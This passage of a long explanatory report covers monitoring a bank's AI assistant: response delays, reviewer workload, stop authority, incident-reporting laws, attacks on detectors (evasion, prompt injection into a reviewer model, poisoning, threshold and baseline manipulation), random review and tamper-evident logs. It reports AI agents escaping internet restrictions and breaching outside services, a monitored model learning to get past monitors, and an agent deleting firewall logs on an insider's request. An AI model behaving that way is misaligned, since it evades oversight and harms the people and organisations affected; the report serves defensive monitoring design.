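In OpenAI's case, 149 of the 164 minutes passed after a person had acknowledged the alert, though news coverage usually mentions the quick alert and human review. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which caused confusion about whether it needed to stop at all, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The agent sent the chatbot 18 more questions after its first successful test but never completed its task, so the delay seems to have done little damage. An agent copying customer records could have done far more damage in the same time.

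OpenAI then responded much more strongly. It permanently abandoned that training run and paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, until 1 October, as The Tribune reports. It also revised its procedures for intervening, according to Mediafax's Romanian report *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. A later review found earlier cases in which agents had reached outside services and the monitor had underrated the alert's severity. In some, the monitor had treated an agent's failure to retrieve information as a sign that it had not gained outside access.

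Other incidents ran longer because nobody noticed them at first. In March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it, as Srikumar and Nguyen report. OpenAI did not learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

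OpenAI later replayed the recorded behaviour of those agents with its new monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Even a response as slow as September's would have been early enough. However, Diario TI notes that OpenAI ran this test itself and that nobody has published an independent validation.

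The bank's time to harm depends on the limit. For a forbidden refund, the bank controls that time by holding the payment. Showing a customer another customer's data does harm as soon as the text appears on the screen, so only a check before display can prevent it. A continuing fault does more harm the longer it lasts. If a bad update causes one in ten refunds to be forbidden ones, the bank loses $17,500 a day (500 refunds of $35), and a 164-minute response would cost it about $2,000.

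Automatic action removes most of the decision delay. NDTV Profit reports that some critical alerts at OpenAI can now pause the affected work while people investigate. At the bank, turning off the refund tool automatically is sensible because an employee can turn it back on in a minute. A person should usually decide whether to shut down the whole assistant, and must be able to do so without relying on the automatic system.

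### How many alarms employees can review

Human review is the most common response to a single alarm. If employees take two minutes per alarm, reviewing 10,890 alarms takes 363 hours, a full day's work for about 45 people. Covering that workload seven days a week, with each employee working five, would require about 64 employees, before allowing for holidays and illness.

| Threshold | Alarms a day | Hours of review | Reviewers needed each day |
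|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50,920 | 1,697 | 212 |
| 0.70 | 10,890 | 363 | 45 |
| 0.90 | 1,699 | 57 | 7 |
| 0.97 | 500 | 17 | 2 |

The bank can also choose the threshold based on how many alarms its staff can review. Ten reviewers working eight hours can handle at most 2,400 alarms a day, so the threshold has to be a little below 0.90. The bank should plan for fewer, because alarms don't arrive evenly. If 2,640 alarms arrived every day, the backlog would grow by 240 a day, and after ten days each new case would wait a full working day, delaying customers whose refunds are on hold.

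The two-minute estimate is also optimistic. An employee can quickly check a refund against the fee list, but needs longer to decide whether an explanation of a loan was misleading. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that such judgements require knowledge of the field as well as skill at sorting alerts. They cite cybersecurity as a warning. Analysts there face thousands of alerts a day and often miss critical ones, and 71 per cent of those in security operations centres report burnout. Reviewers who rush can clear the queue but miss most of the problems in it.

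AI companies are also short of human reviewers. People at Anthropic read roughly thirty summaries a week from the monitoring of its internal coding agents, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code*. Software has to filter out almost everything before a person sees it.

If the bank has too few reviewers to handle the alarms at the threshold it wants, it can have a reviewer model check the alarms first, or have employees review only the alarms for limits where mistakes do the most harm. Raising the threshold without telling managers is worse, because they may go on believing that the monitor catches 90 per cent of failures when it now catches 70.

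### Who has the authority to stop it

Confusion about who may stop a system can delay the response by hours, as it did in September. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) had described this kind of failure three months earlier. The team, which included researchers from the University of Oxford and SaferAI, applied three hazard analysis methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to a generic company that uses AI agents to write its own code. They based the company on laws, research and AI developers' public documents.

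One method traces how a correct command can still lead to harm. The researchers considered an order to shut down an agent that comes after the agent has already done damage. The cause might be a slow approval process, or a warning that was stuck in a queue. Neither requires any component to break. At Anthropic and OpenAI, monitoring of internal coding agents took place after a session had ended, so a warning could arrive after engineers had already added the agent's code to the company's software. (OpenAI has since moved to more frequent checks.)

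Another method looks for duties without an owner. Carlucci and colleagues found four in the public record:

- keeping the rules on access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk and writing quarterly summaries
- pausing, restricting or rerouting a model
- reporting incidents

The documents also named someone who could extend a model's use before an audit was complete, but nobody who could cut it back. The researchers acknowledge that the companies may well have assigned these duties internally without publishing the names. Their findings show only that outsiders can't verify whether anyone has these duties.

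The bank can easily avoid this problem. The person it has already named as responsible for each limit, or a deputy, should be able to act without asking anyone else whenever the assistant is running. The bank should also decide in advance what happens if an automatic stop fails. A rule that the person on call stops the system by hand and asks questions afterwards would probably have saved OpenAI most of the 149 minutes. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that auditors look at the time from alert to intervention, and the bank should record it for every serious alarm.

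The third method looks at how ordinary work can weaken controls that all function as designed. When a company replaces its model, the new one behaves differently immediately, but the monitor still has the old model's settings. Smaller changes build up over months. Staff remove rules that have never caught anything, exceptions to permissions accumulate, and the number of reviewers stays the same while the work grows. People make each of these changes for a sensible reason, but they all reduce safety.

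The researchers' rule for a mismatch is to upgrade the safeguards or restrict the model to what the existing ones can cover. For example, the bank could run a new assistant without the refund tool until it has a new calibration set and threshold.

Reviewers are also less independent than they appear, because even a careful reviewer tends to look for confirmation of the explanation an agent submits with its code. The bank could show employees the ledger and the refund policy first, and the assistant's stated reason only after they have formed a view. These three findings come from public descriptions of how companies should work, not from observation, so nobody has yet measured the size of the effects.

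### Continuing or stopping when the monitor fails

Like other software, monitors can fail. When one does, the bank can either let the assistant keep running unmonitored ("failing open") or stop it ("failing closed").

The case for continuing without monitoring is that most responses are safe. In an hour, the assistant would give about 41,700 responses. About 42 would be unsafe, and the monitor would have caught about 38 of those. Stopping the assistant for that hour would turn away more than 4,000 customers, some with urgent problems. If the monitor fails often and briefly, stopping the assistant each time could do more harm than the unsafe responses.

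The case for stopping is that the estimate of 42 assumes normal conditions, which the bank can't confirm while the monitor is down. The fault that disabled the monitor may also have affected the assistant. If the assistant keeps running unchecked whenever the monitor fails, anyone who wants to misuse it has a reason to make the monitor fail. The Hugging Face breach began in tests that OpenAI's misalignment monitors did not cover.

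The case for stopping is much stronger for payments. Delaying a refund by an hour does little harm, so the system should queue it. The bank can reasonably keep answering questions about opening hours or fees for a short time, perhaps 30 minutes, with the refund tool off and the simple rules still running. After that it should switch to the scripted menu. If only the reviewer model fails, the bank can keep using the classifier and block the 2 per cent of responses that would have been sent to the reviewer.

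This plan works only if the bank notices the failure. A monitor that has stopped working raises no alarms, which can be mistaken for a day with few problems. At 10,890 alarms a day, the bank should normally see about 75 every ten minutes, so ten minutes without any should trigger an alarm, at least during busy hours.

### Reporting incidents to the authorities

Some failures create a legal duty to report. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. Such incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Article 73 is in the same chapter as Article 72, so its start date is uncertain for the same reason. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already requires organisations to report leaks of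 personal data unless they are unlikely to put anyone at risk. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI sets reporting deadlines for signatories that develop the most capable models.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has applied to developers of frontier models (the largest and most capable ones). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law or code | Who reports | Deadline |
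|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 days for a death; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| GDPR | Organisations responsible for the personal data | 72 hours where feasible |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most capable models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
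| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large frontier developers | 72 hours |

A forbidden refund of $35 would not be a serious incident under the AI Act. A credit assistant that turned people down because of their ethnic origin could fall under the Act's Article 73. If the bank were in the EU and its assistant showed a customer somebody else's account, the GDPR would probably apply. US states have their own data breach laws, with different deadlines. The two state AI laws cover companies that develop frontier models, so a bank that only uses one would not report under them.

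These deadlines generally start when the organisation learns of the incident or establishes that it happened. An organisation with a poor monitor can therefore report an incident long after it happened and still meet its deadline. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for medical services and opened some private files. Mediafax reports that OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, 54 days later, and told the Australian government on 10 September, 30 days after that. The authorities said the agent had not accessed any individual's personal data.

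Many incidents also fall outside these definitions. California's law mostly covers incidents that involve death, injury or catastrophic risk, although it includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, OpenAI says there is no clear industry standard for reporting unexpected behaviour that is not a conventional security breach, and is writing its own disclosure framework. The bank's contract should specify how soon the supplier will report such behaviour to the bank, because the law may not require the supplier to report it.

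## Attacks on the detector and its settings, and the defences

A faulty update or an outdated fee list harms the bank by accident, but some people would gain if the monitor failed, and they can adapt to it. A customer can get refunds that the policy forbids without breaking into anything, by finding a wording that scores below 0.70. He can then use that wording repeatedly.

### Who might want the monitor to fail

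NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning sorts attackers by what they control. Some can only send inputs to a system and see the outputs, which NIST calls query access. Others can change documents or web pages that a model will read, or control training data, labels, program code or the model itself. At the bank, this gives five possible attackers.

| Attacker | What a failed monitor would allow | What the attacker can reach |
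|---|---|---|
| Abusive customer | Forbidden refunds | Their own messages, and the replies |
| Author of a document | Misuse of the assistant through somebody else's conversation | Text that the assistant and the reviewer model both read |
| Insider | Refunds for a friend, or a shorter queue of alarms | Labels, thresholds, baselines and the reviewer's instructions |
| Supplier, or someone who has broken into its systems | Hidden faults in what it sells | The detector or reviewer model itself, and its updates |
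| The monitored model | Finishing a task by forbidden means | Its replies, tool calls and written reasoning |

The table includes the monitored model because training can reward behaviour that gets past a monitor, whether or not the model has anything like a motive. Rao and colleagues list identifying deceptive behaviour as an unsolved challenge in monitoring. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, warns that monitoring a model's reasoning misses some misbehaviour and may stop working as models change. It recommends using the method alongside other safeguards.

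Attackers also differ in how much they know about the detector. A customer usually knows nothing, while an insider may know everything. If the bank uses a classifier that anyone can download, a customer can study it and learn nearly as much as an insider. NIST explains that researchers study attackers with full knowledge mainly to test the worst case, and the bank should do the same when it chooses its defences.

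An attack can make the monitor miss unsafe responses or raise so many false alarms that nobody can use it. *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the US non-profit MITRE still updates, includes a less visible kind of damage, in which someone alters a business process to their own benefit but the process still looks fine.

### Misjudging a single input

In an evasion attack, an attacker changes an input so that a classifier misclassifies it, although a person would still understand it correctly. Each successful attack at the bank lets through one forbidden refund or one banned reply, and the attacker can keep attacking until somebody notices.

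Such attacks happen outside laboratories. NIST reports that ID.me, which checks identities by face recognition, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, as people tried to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. Researchers also examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and found that attackers had altered 100 of them to evade it. The attackers had used simple image edits rather than the mathematical methods common in research papers. A bank should therefore test its detector against simple attacks before sophisticated ones.

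The best-known defence is adversarial training, which adds manipulated examples to the training data with their correct labels. Whenever employees confirm that a customer has got past the classifier, the bank can add that conversation and variations on it. Adversarial training works best against attacks that resemble the examples. NIST describes a long history of defences that looked strong until someone attacked them properly. One team bypassed ten methods of detecting manipulated inputs, and another circumvented 13 defences. One analysis found that detecting manipulated inputs is as hard as classifying them correctly, so adding a second program to detect them doesn't avoid the difficulty.

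Adversarial training makes a detector more robust, but it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and makes training more expensive. Another defence runs the model on several randomly altered copies of a prompt and combines the answers. With ten copies, the bank's bill for 20,000 reviews would rise from $200 to $2,000 a day. Anthropic's exchange classifier at first needed about 50 per cent more computing than the pair of classifiers it replaced. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a developer can replace a model that reasons briefly with a smaller, equally capable model that reasons for longer. The smaller model's behaviour is easier for a monitor to predict, but running it takes more computing overall. Giving a weak monitor more computing also helped it to monitor a stronger agent, especially when it could read the agent's reasoning. These results concern how well monitors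 predict behaviour and don't show how well they withstand a deliberate attack.

### Limiting repeated attempts

Attackers without inside knowledge learn by trial and error. According to NIST, recent methods can evade a classifier with typically fewer than 1,000 queries. Much of that research is on images, so the figure for a bank's chat could be quite different, but it suggests that the number of attempts matters.

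The bank can start by keeping its scores private. An attacker who sees a signal fall from 0.82 to 0.74 knows that the last change helped, while one who sees only that the system held the refund learns much less. NIST notes that attacks remain possible even when the attacker sees only the final decision. The classifier should have no public interface, so that only the monitoring software can send text to it. RAND similarly recommends restricting a model's interface to authorised users. It says this helps against model theft and "excessive agency" (giving an AI system more power to act than it needs), both of which are threats catalogued by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses.

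The next defence is to limit attempts. If the bank allows each customer 50 messages a day, 1,000 attempts from one account take 20 days. Someone with many accounts could go faster, and NIST warns that determined, well-funded attackers can get round limits of this kind. Banks can enforce such a limit better than most companies because they check the identity of everyone who opens an account. Repeated attempts are also evidence of an attack. If the monitor has held five refunds for one customer in a week, an employee should look at all of that customer's refunds, including those that scored low.

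### A reviewer model that reads hostile text

Unlike ordinary code, a reviewer model receives its instructions and the material under review as one stream of text, and nothing in the design of a language model reliably keeps the two apart. NIST compares this weakness to a flaw that attackers have exploited in databases for decades. If a letter contains sentences that read like instructions, the reviewer may follow them instead of judging them. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection when the text comes from a third party's document.

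Suppose a customer uploads a letter as proof that the branch promised a refund. The assistant reads the letter and proposes the payment, and then the reviewer reads the same letter. A text that misleads the assistant may well mislead the reviewer too. The check then fails in a case it was meant to catch, and the bank's records show an approved refund.

Marking the letter clearly as material under review helps somewhat, as does using a model whose training taught it to give the bank's instructions priority over text in documents. NIST says that current measures don't give full protection, and advises designers to assume that some attacks will succeed. One way to do this is to divide the work between models with different permissions:

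1. A first model reads the letter. It has no tools and can only fill in a form with fixed fields, such as the date, the branch and the amount promised.
2. Ordinary code checks the form and rejects anything that isn't a date, a known branch or an amount.
3. The reviewer receives the form, the refund policy and the bank's own records, but never the letter. It can answer only "permitted", "forbidden" or "unsure".
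4. Code treats any other answer, or no answer within the time limit, as "unsure" and sends the case to an employee.

The letter can still make the first model fill in a false amount, but it can't pass an instruction to the reviewer. To catch the false amount, the reviewer or an employee has to look for the branch's own note of the promise. But the reviewer no longer sees the letter's tone and details, which might have revealed a forgery.

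PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces defences from ATLAS, suggests a simpler rule for tools, which is to consider blocking automatic tool calls, or asking a person to confirm them, once untrusted text has entered a model's context. At the bank, the system could stop issuing automatic refunds in any conversation with an uploaded document but let the chat continue. If 200 of the day's 5,000 refunds involved a document, employees would need less than seven hours to check them. Even when the reviewer approves a refund, its approval should never override the $200 cap or the check against the ledger.

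### Combining detectors that fail differently

If two detectors each miss 10 per cent of unsafe responses, it is tempting to multiply the two figures and expect the pair to miss only 1 per cent. That is correct only if their mistakes are unrelated. In general,

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses | A misses).

Suppose detector A misses ten out of 100 unsafe responses, and detector B misses eight of the same ten because neither learned to recognise a certain kind of wording. Adding B then reduces the misses from ten to eight. If B missed 10 per cent of unsafe responses independently of A, the pair would be expected to miss only one.

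The 8 per cent figure applies to ordinary unsafe responses, which use the unfamiliar wording only occasionally. An attacker who discovers that wording will use it every time, and the pair will then miss every unsafe response.

Shared weaknesses are common. NIST reports that attacks developed against one model often work on others, and one explanation is that models trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between classes. It also warns that language models used as monitors may fail in the same cases as the model they monitor. Two reviewer models from different suppliers have probably learned from much of the same public text, so they may be more alike than their names suggest. The bank can measure the overlap by running both detectors on its confirmed failures and counting how many of A's misses B also misses, though the estimate will be rough with only ten misses to count.

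DARPA, the US defence research agency, set up a research project on this question. It wrote that recent evidence favoured diverse combinations of classifiers, but that practice had outpaced theory. ATLAS also recommends combinations, because an attack that fools one family of models may fail against others. The evidence comes from particular attacks, so it doesn't show how well a combination will resist a new one.

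For refunds, it is most useful to combine checks that use different data. The ledger check reads payment records, the classifier reads the conversation, and a probe reads the assistant's activations. A customer cannot add an unpaid fee to the ledger by wording a message differently. The classifier and the probe overlap more because both depend on the text.

If the bank acts on an alarm from either detector, an attacker has to fool both. But if each has a 1 per cent false-alarm rate and their mistakes are unrelated, false alarms rise from 9,990 to about 19,900 a day. Requiring both detectors to agree reduces false alarms, but an attacker then needs to fool only one. The cascade works this way, so an attacker can get past it by fooling the weaker stage. This is another reason to send every refund straight to the reviewer.

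### The threshold

An insider can weaken the monitor by raising its threshold, even if the detector is unchanged. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lets another 200 unsafe responses through each day. It also cuts alarms from 10,890 to 1,699, which could look like an improvement to a manager who watches only queue length. The bank should require a second person to approve any change, have a program compare the threshold in use with the approved one, and investigate a sudden fall in alarms as seriously as a sudden rise.

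Outsiders can also weaken the monitor without getting any messages past the detector, by setting off so many false alarms that the operator raises the threshold. Suppose the bank has set the threshold at 0.90 because its ten reviewers can handle at most 2,400 alarms a day. If a group of customers sends harmless messages that set off 1,000 more alarms, the total rises to 2,699 and a backlog builds up. The quick remedy is to raise the threshold to 0.97, but the detection rate then falls from 70 to 40 per cent, so the monitor misses 300 more unsafe responses a day.

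To resist this, the bank can group alarms by customer, so that a hundred alarms from one person become one case. It can also turn off automatic refunds for that customer until an employee has reviewed the case. Setting the threshold automatically from the length of the queue would be a mistake, because anyone who can lengthen the queue could then move the threshold.

### Training and calibration data

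Some of the examples a detector learns from come from people who may want it to fail. Adding examples that harm the detector to its training data is called poisoning. MITRE lists poisoned training data among the ways attackers keep a foothold in a system after losing their original access. If the bank closes an abusive customer's account but keeps the conversations in its training data, those conversations can still affect the classifier.

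Poisoning attacks are older than language models. NIST describes research from 2008 in which specially written spam made an email filter block more legitimate messages. General damage like this shows up in the usual performance figures. Targeted poisoning is much harder to find. It changes the detector's output only for a few cases, or only when a hidden trigger appears in the input, so the average detection rate on 10,000 test conversations would hardly change.

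Careful labelling isn't a complete defence. In what NIST calls clean-label poisoning, the attacker supplies the examples while somebody honest supplies the labels. The bank is in this position whenever employees label conversations that customers wrote. It can reduce the risk in several ways:

- Draw training conversations at random from all traffic, instead of relying on complaints and ratings that customers choose to send.
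- Limit how many conversations can come from one customer.
- Record where each example came from, who labelled it and when, so that the bank can remove everything from a source it no longer trusts.
- Test each new batch by training with and without it, and reject the batch if results get worse on a trusted set that no customer could influence.

One published method applies the last test to every example, which would be far too slow for a large classifier but is feasible for a monthly batch. PromptRiskDB's copy of the ATLAS guidance adds that a model that keeps learning needs its data cleaned repeatedly. *Protecting the Protector* (Parikh, 2018), a talk at the Black Hat security conference, reported that a combination of models had removed attack traffic from a detector's training data. None of these measures solves targeted poisoning, which NIST calls notoriously hard to defend against. NIST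 also cites a proof that limits what any defence can do when an attacker targets a whole subgroup.

A supplier can deliver a detector that somebody has already poisoned. Researchers have shown that hidden triggers can survive further training by the customer. The supplier can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file, which lets the bank confirm that nobody changed the file on the way, but not that the original was harmless. NIST therefore advises treating models as untrusted components and limiting what their outputs can do.

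The calibration set needs even more care than the training data because it is so small. With 500 safe conversations and a target of 5 per cent, the average rule sets the threshold at the 25th highest score, so 24 conversations exceed it. If ten unsafe conversations with very high scores are added to the set and labelled as safe, the rule still allows 24 of the 510 conversations to exceed the threshold. The unsafe conversations take ten of those places, which raises the threshold to the 15th highest score among the safe conversations. With 26 unsafe conversations, the threshold would be one of the unsafe scores, and the monitor would catch very little.

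The bank's figures would not show this. With ten wrong labels, the live false-alarm rate would fall from about 5 to 3 per cent, which would look like an improvement. Only the highest scores determine the threshold, so a second employee can recheck the top 25 conversations in a few hours. If any labels were wrong, the employee corrects them and checks the conversations that replace them in the top 25.

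### A baseline that updates itself

If the bank recalculates its baseline from recent traffic, harmful changes in the traffic shift the baseline just as harmless ones do, so an attacker can move it deliberately. NIST describes the problem in industrial plants, where engineers often retrain detectors on operating data because sensor readings drift as the plant ages. An attacker who can imitate a damaged sensor's readings during retraining can train the detector to accept them, and the detector then misses the real attack.

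At the bank, the assistant normally grants 12 per cent of refund requests. Suppose the monitor compares each week's share with the average of the previous four weeks and raises an alarm if they differ by more than 2 percentage points. More and more customers then learn how to talk the assistant into refunds, and the share rises by half a percentage point a week.

| Week | Share granted | Average of previous four weeks | Gap from moving baseline | Gap from frozen baseline of 12% |
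|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 12.0% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 14.0% | 12.75% | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 14.5% | 13.25% | 1.25 | 2.5 (alarm) |
| 10 | 17.0% | 15.75% | 1.25 | 5.0 (alarm) |
| 14 | 19.0% | 17.75% | 1.25 | 7.0 (alarm) |

The moving baseline never raises an alarm, however long the rise continues. It would miss any steady rise of up to 0.8 points a week, because its average always lags by two and a half weeks. A frozen baseline raises an alarm in week 5.

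The bank should keep both a frozen baseline and a moving one. The frozen baseline detects slow change, but after a legitimate change in policy it raises an alarm every week until someone updates it. The moving baseline adjusts by itself and still detects a sudden jump. Only a named person should be able to replace the frozen baseline, after checking a sample of recent decisions against the refund policy. Old baselines are also worth keeping, because a series of small approved updates can hide a slow change.

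### Why a calibrated guarantee doesn't cover an attacker

Both calibration rules require new requests to be exchangeable with last month's traffic, and a customer who chooses his words to get a low score violates that requirement. Schirmer and colleagues add that a monitor is vulnerable to the same attacks as the signal it relies on.

A guarantee about false alarms can hold during an attack and still offer no protection, since a monitor that never raises an alarm also satisfies it. A guarantee about missed detections describes only the average over past failures, and an attacker can change the mix. Suppose the monitor catches 900 of 1,000 unsafe responses a day, and an attacker then adds 200 of a kind that it always misses. The detection rate falls from 90 to 75 per cent, while the number of alarms stays the same. This happens even though the calibration was correct, because the attacker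 chose a kind of response from the 10 per cent that the bank had agreed to miss.

Recalibrating on the new attacks helps until the attackers change their approach. Some methods, such as randomised smoothing, do give guarantees against an adversary. Randomised smoothing runs a classifier on many copies of an input with random noise added and takes the most common answer. For some inputs, it can then prove that no change below a certain size would alter that answer. This suits images, where a small change in the numbers is a small change in the picture, better than text, where a customer can completely rewrite a request without changing its meaning.

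### Random review

Random review avoids this difficulty because the randomness comes from the bank and not from the traffic. If employees check a random 5 per cent of refunds, every forbidden refund has a 5 per cent chance of review, whatever the customer wrote and whatever score it received. For a review rate r and n bad events, the chance of reviewing at least one is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

With ten forbidden refunds, this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 per cent. With 59, it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or 95 per cent.

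| Bad events | 1% reviewed | 5% reviewed | 20% reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| 59 | 45% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 299 | 95% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

A 5 per cent sample of the 5,000 daily refunds is 250 cases. At two minutes each, reviewing them takes a little over eight hours, or roughly one employee's day. Reviewing 5 per cent of all the assistant's responses would mean checking 50,000 a day and would need more than 200 employees, so people will have to sample ordinary conversation at a much lower rate than refunds.

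The sample also roughly limits how much an attacker can take unnoticed. Each refund is capped at $200, so 59 forbidden refunds cost the bank at most $11,800, and by then there is a 95 per cent chance that an employee has reviewed at least one of them.

This assumes that employees recognise every forbidden refund they review. If they recognise only 80 per cent, the effective review rate is 4 per cent, the chance of catching at least one of 59 forbidden refunds falls to 91 per cent, and it would take 74 to reach 95 per cent. Employees should therefore judge sampled cases without seeing the detector's score, since a low score would encourage them to approve. They also need the ledger and the branch's notes, because a story that convinced the assistant may convince them too.

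The selection of refunds for review has to be unpredictable. If the bank checks every twentieth refund, or only those above $100, an insider can avoid the check and a patient customer may work out how. Choosing at random after the assistant has proposed the refund is safer. The bank can review large refunds more often, as long as small ones always have some chance of review.

When employees find a forbidden refund that the monitor missed, they should search past conversations for others like it. Finding one case out of 59 may lead them to the rest, and the bank can use them all to retrain the detector. Random review offers little protection against a single serious event. If the assistant shows one customer another's account once, a 5 per cent sample will miss it 19 times out of 20.

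## Protecting logs, alerts and access to the monitor

Random review, like the other defences, depends on records. An employee who rechecks a refund reads what the monitor stored about it, so anyone who can delete or edit that record can hide a bad refund without fooling the detector. The monitor is also ordinary software, with passwords, disks and network connections, so the bank has to secure it as carefully as its payment system.

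### The path of one record

For example, the $35 refund scored 0.82, and the system held it for an employee. Its record passes through five steps, and at each one the bank can lose one or more of four properties. Completeness means that every event has a record, and integrity means that nobody has altered the records. Availability means that people can get records and alerts when they need them, and confidentiality means that nobody else can read them.

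| Step | What the bank can lose | Example | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Completeness | A refund goes out and leaves no record | Numbered records, compared with the ledger |
| Transport | Integrity, confidentiality | Someone reads or changes the record on the network | Encryption and signatures |
| Storage | Integrity, availability | An insider edits the record, or a full disk overwrites it | Separate storage, backups and a tamper-evident log |
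| Alert | Availability | The message never reaches an employee | Heartbeats and a second alert route |
| Reader | Confidentiality | An employee looks up a neighbour's debts | Access by role, and a record of who read what |

Logs are difficult to collect because one conversation involves several systems, including the app, the server that runs the model and the payment software. Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging across systems as a barrier to monitoring. If the payment server's clock is two seconds slow, the log can show a refund leaving before the employee approved it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, published in 2024 with agencies from eight other countries, recommends one trustworthy time source for all systems. It also recommends timestamps in Coordinated Universal Time, ideally to the millisecond, and a unique identifier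 for each event. The bank should take its record of a refund from the payment software, not the assistant.

The guidance recommends protecting records in transit and storage with TLS 1.3, a version of the encryption that protects web pages, and cryptographic checks that reveal any change. Servers should send records promptly, because sending them once an hour can delay an alarm by an hour. The guidance also calls for central storage on a separate part of the network, with backups, because some attackers edit or delete local logs to avoid detection.

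Logs can also be lost without an attack. Many systems overwrite their oldest records when they run out of space, so a log with room for 90 days of normal traffic holds only 45 days if traffic doubles. The bank needs a warning well before the disk is full. Storing logs centrally also makes the system that analyses them an attractive target and a single point of failure.

### Making changes to a log visible

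Engineers can make a log tamper-evident, so that anyone who checks it can tell whether somebody has changed it. The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a record of any length into a short code called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 32-byte hash. The same record always gives the same hash, but changing a recorded signal from 0.82 to 0.62 gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different records with the same SHA-256 hash.

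An insider who edits a record can simply replace its hash as well. A hash chain makes this harder by including the previous hash in each new one:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ),

where H is the hash function. Suppose the held refund is record 500,000 of the day's million. If the insider changes it, its hash no longer matches, and neither do the 500,000 hashes after it. To hide the change, he has to recalculate them all, but an ordinary computer can do that in seconds. The chain therefore protects the log only if someone outside his control already has a later hash. If the bank sends the latest hash to its outside auditor every ten minutes, he has at most ten minutes to make a change that the auditor could not detect.

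A chain is a clumsy way to prove that one record belongs to the log. The auditor would need the 500,000 later records to recalculate the chain, and these contain other customers' conversations. A Merkle tree solves this by combining hashes in pairs. With eight records, it works as follows:

1. Hash each record, which gives h₁ to h₈.
2. Hash neighbouring pairs, so that h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), and likewise for h₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈.
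3. Hash the results in pairs, which gives h₁₂₃₄ and h₅₆₇₈.
4. Hash those two together. The result is the root, which depends on all eight records.

The bank publishes the root. To prove later that record 3 was in the log, it gives the auditor record 3 and the hashes h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈, without revealing anyone else's conversation. The auditor hashes record 3, combines the result with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂ to get h₁₂₃₄, and combines that with h₅₆₇₈. If the final result equals the published root, the record is genuine.

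The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each level has half as many hashes as the one below it. For a log of eight records, the proof needs three hashes because 2³ = 8. For a million records it needs 20, because 2¹⁹ is 524,288 and 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes per hash, that proof is 640 bytes. Doubling the number of records adds one hash.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, uses these trees in several designs. Its draft *Key Transparency Protocol* (2025) distinguishes the inclusion proof just described from a consistency proof, which shows that a newer log extends an older one. The bank's auditor could use a consistency proof to confirm that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's.

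IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) applies the method to public logs of certificates, the files that websites use to prove their identity. The operator of a log issues a signed timestamp for a certificate, and anyone who has seen the timestamp can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log. If the operator can't provide that proof, the timestamp is evidence that the log has not worked correctly. The bank's log server could issue similar timestamps for the assistant's records.

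The bank should send its root to more than one outsider, such as its auditor and its regulator. A dishonest operator could keep two versions of the log and show each outsider a different one, but the IETF points out that they can detect this by comparing roots.

A Merkle tree cannot show that the bank recorded an event, or that it recorded the event accurately. If a faulty program writes 0.12 when the detector's score was 0.82, the tree protects the wrong number. The bank needs other evidence to find missing or false records. If the ledger shows 5,000 refunds in a day and the log contains 4,998 checks, then either two refunds bypassed the monitor or two records are missing. Gaps in the record numbers reveal some other missing records. To look for false scores, the bank can rerun the same version of the detector on a sample of stored conversations and compare the scores.

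### Who may change the monitor

The assistant should have no write access to the monitor's code, settings or logs, even if nobody suspects the model of trying to deceive anyone. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes an agent that installs software updates and has broad permission to change files. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, although the insider has no authority to order this.

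The guidance recommends isolating agents so that they can't write to logs at all. An instruction in the prompt is a weaker protection, since a model may ignore it or follow a conflicting request. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Monitor*, which sets out Australian government policy, uses an agent that isn't allowed to delete audit logs as an example of one to watch closely. The bank should withhold permission to change logs and raise an alarm if the assistant tries, because it has no legitimate reason to do so.

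A separate program can write the records instead. It copies each reply and tool call and sends the copies to the log using a key that lets it add records but not change or remove them.

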